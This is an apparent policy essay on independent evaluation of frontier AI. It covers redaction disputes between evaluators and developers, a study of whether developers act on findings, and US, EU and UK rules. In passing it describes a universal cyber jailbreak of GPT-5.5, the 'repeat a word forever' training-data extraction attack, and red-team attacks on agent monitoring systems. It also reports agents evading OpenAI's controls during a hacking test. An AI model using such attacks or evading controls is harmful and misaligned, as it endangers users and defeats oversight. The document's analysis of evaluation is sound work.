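Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take secrets to a competitor. One of the two people said the proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second precaution would reduce leaks, but it would also make a small evaluator more dependent on one company and comparisons between companies harder.

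In Reuters' account, as summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed only secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve new firms' reports until those firms had learned how its models work.

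Anthropic's reply describes its practice more accurately than it describes its contracts. A week later, METR published the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic had the right to veto that review, even though it had worked with METR for years. The reviewers had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangements in October, and they expected different terms in future. A new firm's inexperience is a good reason for the company to check its drafts for errors but a poor reason for a veto, because a firm that mistakes one harmless result for a dangerous one can still be right about the next.

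### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked under better terms when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave METR more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

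The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then.

| Part of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
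| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, from public and private evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

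METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, they said on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the results.

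These figures concern well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable answer. AP (2026) reported the finding more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress on open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next, may have been slower.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the information they covered.

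From the public evidence alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had almost tripled. METR said that private evidence helped it settle on a factor of about two. This is a reason to lean towards that figure, but readers cannot check the claim. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

The hidden evidence would not have settled the question either. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A wider group of readers is especially useful in such cases, because someone with a different background may notice what the first group overlooked.

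A company can also keep something out of a report by dropping part of the evaluation. Halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion by then, so there was nothing to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR disclosed it. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so its mild description of the redactions in this case may understate its frustration.

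Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. Under a stricter rule, Anthropic might have shown METR much less, and the public might never have learned that the company privately thought it plausible that it had already passed a factor of 2.

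### A request from the British parliament

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation. Nine days later, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. Byrne gave the company until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

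Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on the day of the deadline. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She gave this reason for all the redactions and did not discuss them individually. She accepted that withholding the information made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

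Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping such material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is sound, because the harm White described would occur only if competitors saw the material. Anthropic's best answer would be that a parliamentary committee may not keep the material secret. In November 2018, another House of Commons committee forced a visiting American businessman to hand over internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and it published many of them the following month. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report on its premises without taking a copy. They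 would need help interpreting it, which the UK AISI could provide, since it already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models.

### Attackers, competitors and embarrassment

The two general reasons Anthropic has given for withholding information from the public are that it could help malicious actors or that it is commercially sensitive, as details of computing power and training are. Some information would merely embarrass the company. A right to redact "any non-public information" covers all three kinds, although the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

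The public usually loses little when details that would help an attacker are withheld. People can learn that a filter failed, how often, and for how long, without learning the words that got past it. Once the company has repaired the filter, it can often release those words too. A working method for making a pathogen more dangerous should stay secret permanently, because no software update can remove the danger.

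Information that would help a competitor is harder to deal with. A developer that could not protect its training methods would probably let fewer outsiders in. Anthropic can also defend this kind of secrecy on safety grounds, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, publishing a method that speeds it up would add to the danger. But the same material can be important evidence about risk, as a person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters. For example, both a rival and a legislator would want to know how quickly a company's algorithms are improving.

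Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing more of this evidence. She thinks outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to rely on them for every difficult scientific judgment. Developers learn about one another's safety methods mainly through publications, because sharing details privately with a rival is socially and legally difficult. Independent scientists need the evidence to help write safety standards. And if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful team from one that is too friendly with the company.

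Cotra accepts that evaluators will never be able to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code. She still thought a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. No reader could do that with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which METR published six weeks after her essay.

Commercial secrets also lose their value as competitors catch up, so a redaction made for commercial reasons could expire after a year or two. By then, Anthropic's figures for October 2026 would be much less useful to a rival but would still help historians and people writing standards.

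Avoiding embarrassment to the company is the weakest reason for secrecy. If managers ignored a warning, publishing that fact would harm only the company, and customers and regulators would have good reason to want to know. Yet evaluators may withhold such information without being asked. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, which is ordinary good practice. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. A reader commented that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Readers cannot learn about this kind of restraint from a notice about redactions, which covers only what the company removed.

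An evaluator who has read the full text can at least judge the reasons for the cuts. In March, METR (2026) assessed how much Anthropic had removed from its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and whether the company's public reasons were good. According to Brinsa, in November METR only recorded Anthropic's reason, without endorsing it. Evaluators could tell readers a good deal without revealing secrets by labelling each cut as a matter of security, competition or neither.

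### Researchers without a contract

People who test public products uninvited can usually publish their findings without the developer's approval. But they have accepted the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close their accounts. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he reported that its model reproduced copyrighted film images, and banned him again when he opened a new account to continue testing. In September 2024, OpenAI warned users who tried to uncover the hidden reasoning of its o1 model that they could lose access. One of the users it warned ran a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems.

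Researchers who get around a safeguard may also worry about American laws against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue. The policy concerns security flaws, so someone who tests a model for racial bias can't be sure it covers them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies, based largely on practice in software security. First, researchers would follow published rules and report flaws on a standard form, so that developers could reproduce and rank them more easily. Second, developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who keep to the rules, an arrangement known as a "safe harbor". Third, a shared system would pass each report to everyone it affects, because a trick that defeats one company's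 model often works on others. Without such a system, a researcher who warns only one developer before publishing may put other developers' customers at risk.

In a 2023 case of coordinated reporting, researchers found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes began to output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later, which gave the company time to respond before the public learned about the flaw.

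The main difficulty with a safe harbor is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. A company that sees someone asking about nerve agents has to decide within minutes whether to block the account, before it can read any resulting paper. It could register researchers in advance, but it would then be choosing its own critics. A university or non-profit could do the vetting instead. The company could also block a suspicious account at once and restore it quickly if it found that the owner had followed the rules.

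### Between secrecy and publication

One compromise is to give the full report to a government body and a shorter version to the public. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR proposed that developers could share sensitive information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR also recognised that disclosure might give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. A company that must pass on every alarming result can protect itself by running fewer tests, which is another reason to let evaluators choose some of the tests.

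A government that receives the full report may keep too much of it secret. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing programme after reaching an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under freedom of information law. Confidential reporting to a regulator is therefore most useful where the regulator can order a company to act and someone outside the government can check whether it did.

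Evaluators could also report their findings to the developer's board, and the AI Evaluator Forum asks for direct access to it in an open letter. Directors already see trade secrets and can overrule a chief executive who has ignored a warning, but they have less reason to act when the whole company would gain from silence.

Evaluators can also prevent a company from avoiding criticism by quietly correcting its report. After its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR published both the original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. It advised people to read the original. Anthropic could then improve its report without hiding the original problems from readers.

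When an evaluator and a developer disagree about a redaction, the developer usually decides at present, and none of these arrangements settles who should. A small independent panel could read the disputed passage, ask the company what harm publication would cause, and set a date for releasing anything it allowed the company to withhold. In METR's November assessment, such a panel might have kept the details of Anthropic's training methods secret but released the company's forecasts. A rival would learn from the forecasts what Anthropic expects to achieve, but much less about how it plans to do so.

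## Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An evaluator with the right to publish a finding still cannot make the developer fix the fault. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler examined how often developers respond to findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They could not identify a specific public response to about six in seven of the serious findings. Developers may have fixed many more faults than this suggests, because the study could count only what companies had announced.

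### How the study counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. From these, the researchers kept 211 adverse test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and could point to a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. This step would exclude a test in which a model failed to carry out a cyberattack, or a bad result for a model that the report did not identify.

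Because the study uses the developers' own frameworks, a company can't easily dismiss a finding as irrelevant to safety. But these frameworks focus on catastrophes. OpenAI's, for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A finding about insults in Tamil might fall outside them, so the study may reveal little about how companies respond to such harms.

Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each of these, they looked for a specific measure by the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The measure had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found no such measure for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%) and found one for the other 25.

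Governments rarely acted on the findings either. The researchers documented that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

### What the 86% leaves open

Under the study's definition, a company has responded if it explains itself, whether or not it repairs the model, as the table shows.

| What the company did | Would it count as a response? | Did the fault go away? |
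|---|---|---|
| Repaired the fault and credited the finding | Yes | Yes |
| Announced the repair without crediting the finding | No | Yes |
| Repaired the fault in private | No | Yes |
| Credited the finding and added a safeguard that does not work | Yes | No |
| Did nothing | No | No |

The study's 86% figure does not show how many faults companies fixed. It would be the same if companies had quietly repaired all 154 faults, or if none of the 25 documented measures had worked, though neither extreme is likely. The researchers report only limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that others can attribute and verify.

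Companies probably do fix some problems without announcing it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes developers improving their safeguards after feedback on specific attacks. Developers sometimes have good reason to keep the details quiet, because a detailed account of a repair could help the next attacker. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and the researchers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A redaction that hides a fault like these can also hide its repair.

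Some findings may never reach anyone who could act on them. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many researchers do not report the flaws they discover, or tell only one of the affected developers. Companies also had less than four months to respond to findings from August 2026 before the study came out.

These explanations are only a partial excuse. If companies have repaired most of the 154 faults, they could easily have shown it by publishing the date of each report and repair.

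### Evidence that would settle it

The simplest way to check whether a company fixed a reported problem is to repeat the original test on the current model. If a jailbreak worked in 30 of 100 attempts in May and works in none in November, the company has at least blocked that jailbreak. Evaluators should also try new variants, since a company can train a model to refuse the exact requests in a report. If the company has withdrawn the model, evaluators could look at dated records of what the staff changed and why.

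If a flaw is gone when evaluators retest, that does not prove their report led to the repair, because newer models often improve for other reasons. Evaluators could measure the effect of reporting by using minor flaws that endanger nobody. They might find 60, report a random 30 immediately, and hold back the others for three months. If 24 of the reported flaws were gone by then, but only 9 of the unreported ones, about 9 of the 24 would probably have disappeared anyway, and the reports would account for about 15. Nobody should run this experiment on flaws that could help with a weapon, so it would not show directly how companies treat the findings that matter most.

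### OpenAI's response on gpt-oss

The best public record of a company responding to outside advice comes from OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss. Before releasing the model's weights, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its attempt to retrain the model for harmful purposes. According to OpenAI's model card, the reviewers received a draft of its paper on the work, unpublished details of the training data and an hour to question the paper's authors.

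OpenAI kept the scope narrow. A recommendation had to help bring out the model's dangerous abilities or add useful tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The ProtocolQA test describes laboratory procedures that contain a serious error and asks the model how to fix them. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the result on this test could decide whether a model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk. METR asked for further checks on the test and for training on similar material. OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version because the old one had overestimated their performance. It also added training examples with deliberate errors and built a new troubleshooting test.

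The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's recommendations, while METR's table lists 8, probably because METR considers one urgent request only partly addressed.

OpenAI's card explains why it rejected the other three urgent recommendations:

- A reviewer wanted every test to give the model several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little from repeating it everywhere.
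- OpenAI declined to compare refusals by open and closed models, because its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in questions used in testing.
- A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its risk thresholds, because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same safety signal, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope.

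The first two reasons are plausible. The third deserves more suspicion, because ProtocolQA was the test on which o3 fell short. If a model must beat experts on every test to count as "High", keeping a test that models fail makes it easier to conclude that they are below the threshold. OpenAI's new troubleshooting test gives its position some support, since o3 scored below experts there too.

Outsiders can't tell how much ProtocolQA affected the decision, because OpenAI has not published its thresholds. OpenAI partly addressed METR's request for clear criteria. It first described a "holistic process", and when METR asked again, said it had registered thresholds internally in advance. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the registration procedure. METR had also planned to compare the draft and published papers to show how OpenAI had followed up on this request, but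 OpenAI said drafts were confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison, which it did.

OpenAI gives no reasons in the card for not adopting eight less urgent recommendations. Even so, few developers have published this much about their response to advice. The Belfer Center's count would probably exclude this case, because the reviewers recommended better tests rather than reporting a dangerous result. Their advice improved OpenAI's evidence, but OpenAI still concluded that the retrained model was below "High" and released the weights.

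### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

In 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's red team found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many requests. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

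The company clearly acted on the finding, but nobody outside it confirmed that its update worked. The update may well have blocked the jailbreak. Fixing the configuration and repeating the attack would have shown whether it did, and would have taken much less work than finding the jailbreak.

Other responses in 2026 changed documents or plans. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, though a better report does not make the model safer. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would isolate its test environments, restrict their internet access and use more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. An outsider would have to inspect those environments to know whether OpenAI has made the changes it promised.

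### What other industries do after a finding

The Belfer Center compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Three American examples show how such procedures work.

| | Aviation: order to repair an aircraft | Medicines: warning letter after a factory inspection | Finance: inspection of an audit firm |
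|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | A number of flights, hours or days | 15 working days to reply | 12 months to correct weak quality controls |
| Retest | Any inspection or test that the order specifies | Often a second inspection | The regulator judges whether the firm has corrected them |
| Penalty | The aircraft may not fly | Seizure of products, or a court order | The regulator publishes the criticism |

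The November 2020 order that ended the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX let airlines return each aircraft to service only after they had installed new flight control software, tested the sensor system that had contributed to the crashes, and completed a test flight.

These industries also make particular people responsible. In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its accounts, and can go to prison if they knowingly certify false ones. A company that sells medicines in the European Union must name a qualified person to oversee side-effect monitoring. When no particular person is responsible, a warning can pass between departments that each believe another is dealing with it.

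A procedure can also require a reply to recommendations without requiring that they be accepted. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order repairs. When it sends the transport secretary a recommendation, the secretary has 90 days to say in writing whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and must give reasons for a refusal. OpenAI voluntarily did roughly the same for the urgent recommendations on gpt-oss.

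The procedure used in finance may be the most useful model for AI. The regulator keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls private for a year and publishes it only if the firm has not dealt with the problem by then. Under a similar rule, an AI developer worried about embarrassment would have a reason to fix faults quickly.

All these procedures begin after somebody has found a problem. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluators let companies continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. A drug manufacturer, by contrast, has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. A response procedure can answer only part of this objection. It can shift the burden to a company with a serious open finding by requiring it to show that it has repaired the fault before giving more people access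 to the model.

### One finding from report to retest

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator gives a programming agent 500 tasks. In 20 of them (4%), the agent copies a customer's password into a public message while asking for help with an error. The evaluator sends the developer the records and rates the finding as serious.

The developer names its head of product engineering as the person responsible. Within five days her team reproduces the fault and stops the agent from posting publicly, to protect customers while the engineers look for the cause. By day 15 she has to accept the finding in full or in part, or reject it with reasons. She could reject it if, for example, the "passwords" turned out to be obvious dummies, and the evaluator could then ask an independent panel to decide. In this case she accepts it and agrees to a target rate below 0.5%, which the evaluator must confirm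 with 95% confidence.

On day 30 the company announces that it has retrained the agent. The evaluator repeats the original 500 tasks and finds no leaked passwords. It then runs 500 new tasks that the company has never seen, and the agent leaks a password in 11 of them, or 2.2%. The retraining stopped the leaks on the tasks in the report but cut the underlying leak rate by only about half. Without the retest, the company could have truthfully announced that it had acted on the finding and that the agent now passed the original test.

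The engineers find that the agent recognises passwords only in the formats that appeared in the report, and they add a filter that catches others. To meet the target, the agent must now complete about 600 new tasks without a leak, which an agent that leaked in 0.5% of tasks would do only about 5% of the time. The evaluator also checks that the agent can still do ordinary work, since an agent that refuses every task would leak nothing. On day 55 the agent passes, and the company restores public posting. The company and the evaluator both publish the dates and the leak rates before and after the repair. The evaluator repeats the test on the next model in case the leaks return.

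If the agent had still failed on day 60, public posting would have stayed off, and the evaluator could have published the finding without the details an attacker would need. Losing a feature that customers want is a stronger incentive to fix the problem than criticism in a report.

### Would companies invite fewer evaluators?

A procedure like this might discourage companies from letting evaluators in. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations (2026)* points out that most outside evaluation happens because a company has agreed to it or paid for it, and that it relies on the goodwill of a few companies. If each invitation could lead to deadlines and the loss of a product feature, a company might invite fewer evaluators, choose lenient ones or ask them narrower questions. Its engineers might also work on findings that have deadlines before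 a worse problem that only they know about.

If a response procedure led companies to invite fewer evaluators, its effect on the number of repairs would depend on how much it raised the share of reported faults they repair. If a company invites ten evaluators who each report five faults, and it repairs a fifth of them, it makes ten repairs. If the procedure raised that share to four-fifths but the company invited only six evaluators, it would make 24. The company would have to cut its invitations by more than three-quarters before repairs fell. But this calculation treats all faults as equally serious, and a company might cancel the evaluations most likely to find serious ones.

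Companies would have less incentive to refuse invited evaluators if the same deadlines applied to findings from people they did not invite. Refusing would then gain a company little on its public products, and it would lose the chance to hear about faults privately and early. This doesn't work for models that exist only inside the company, because outsiders usually can't test them without an invitation. Legal duties could help there. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028.

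Companies may also come to want outside checks. An August 2026 article in Fortune argues that independent verification could become a signal customers trust and make it possible to insure against catastrophic AI risks, which insurers cannot easily assess today. An insurer could charge a company more while a serious finding was unresolved. This is mostly a prediction so far, and a company growing quickly without such insurance may see little reason to change.

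Deadlines that cover only serious findings need not burden developers heavily. The Belfer Center's 179 findings came from 42 months of reports, or about four a month across all developers. The number would probably rise if evaluators knew companies had to answer, but a company that can train a frontier model could still spare a few engineers to reply. A reasonable first step would be to require only a written answer and a retest, with penalties for companies that repeatedly miss their deadlines.

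## What do laws and public commitments require?

Penalties for missed deadlines require a law. No law in the United States yet requires developers to let outsiders test a frontier model, though Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. The European Union already has binding rules, and most leading developers have accepted outside evaluation, subject to two exceptions, as a way of complying with them. Nearly all other measures are voluntary promises or bills that have not become law.

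| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is tested, and by whom | When, and with what access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding; Code voluntary | The most capable models, by the developer and, under the Code, outsiders | Before and after release; access "adequate" for the task | Developer reduces the risk or holds the model back; Commission can fine it |
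| California SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | No outside test required | Developer reports any outside testing at release | Fines for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | No outside test required | Developer reports any outside testing at release | Fines for breaking the law's reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Large developers, by an independent auditor | Yearly check of compliance | State attorney general can seek fines |
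| White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies, by an auditor each one hires | Auditor hired by 31 December; no finishing date | A board committee reviews the findings |
| US and UK government testing | Voluntary | Models that developers submit, by government staff | Before or after release, often with weaker safeguards | Developer decides |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Large developers, by auditors; the largest also by licensed verifiers | Yearly audits and reports at least every six months; unredacted records, staff and systems | Fines, or an emergency order to stop |

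### Europe's rules and their two exceptions

The AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators.

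That duty comes from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted for the European Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, but it can try to satisfy the Commission in another way.

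Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model. According to the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, this requirement was kept after earlier discussions about removing it. A company may skip the outside evaluation in two cases.

One exception to outside evaluation applies when the new model is "similarly safe" to a model that has already gone through the Code's process. The company compares the two models' benchmark scores and checks for differences in design or ability that could raise the risk. This spares evaluators from repeating months of work on a trivial update. But similar models can behave differently, as the two versions of Gemini 4 did in Gray Swan's tests. The company also makes the comparison itself, so it decides, at least at first, whether outsiders need to evaluate the new model.

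The other exception applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The European think tank interface had argued for excusing companies only after a four-week search, because new evaluation firms would then know there was work for them. The final Code gives a public call of at least 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is weak because the company also sets the terms of the job. If it offers low pay, two weeks of access and a strict secrecy clause, it may truthfully report that no qualified team applied.

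After a model's release, signatories of the Code must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on disclosure. This promise resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it covers only evaluators whom the company has accepted.

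If a test goes badly, the developer first judges the result against its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, and have it restricted or withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how strict it will be. The Act is written for models placed on the European market, so a prototype that never leaves the company, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside it.

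### What California counts as an incident

California's SB 53 was the first American state law aimed at frontier AI safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The report must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require developers to use any.

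Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control now counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a criminal group stole a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would have nothing to report under the theft category, even though the danger had already begun.

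Another category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face describe no injuries, so the loss-of-control category would not apply, and it is unclear whether the deception category would. The agents did evade OpenAI's controls, but they did so during a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute whether that test was designed to provoke deception.

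### New York dropped its audits and Illinois kept them

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that required a yearly independent audit and prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, contains neither rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law will require companies to report incidents within 72 hours and disclose any use of outside evaluators. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

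New York dropped the audit requirement from its AI safety law even though outside audits had expert support. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's working group on AI policy had recommended them, though California's law doesn't require them either. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes New York's change to months of negotiation with heavy industry influence.

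Illinois enacted an AI safety law in July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

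The auditor checks whether a company followed its own published framework, and this can favour companies that promise little. Suppose one developer promises an outside biology test for every model, and another promises one "where appropriate". If neither commissions a test for a minor update, the first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. The first company may then adopt vaguer wording the next year. This kind of audit can expose a broken promise, but someone else has to judge whether the promise was good enough.

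### The White House accord

The six companies signed their accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company will partner with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditor's reports. The controls are meant to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and to stop models from hacking other systems.

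The original text had no dates. The White House added some on 3 December, and Stan lists them. By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards an auditor would check them against.

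Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a firm that helped design a company's controls might later approve them. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave a gap. For example, Accenture's other business with Anthropic does not clearly break its terms.

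The accord has no announced means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows the companies' progress. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models. No statute sets a penalty for ignoring the task force, but a company that did so would risk the president's displeasure, which can be costly for a firm with government contracts.

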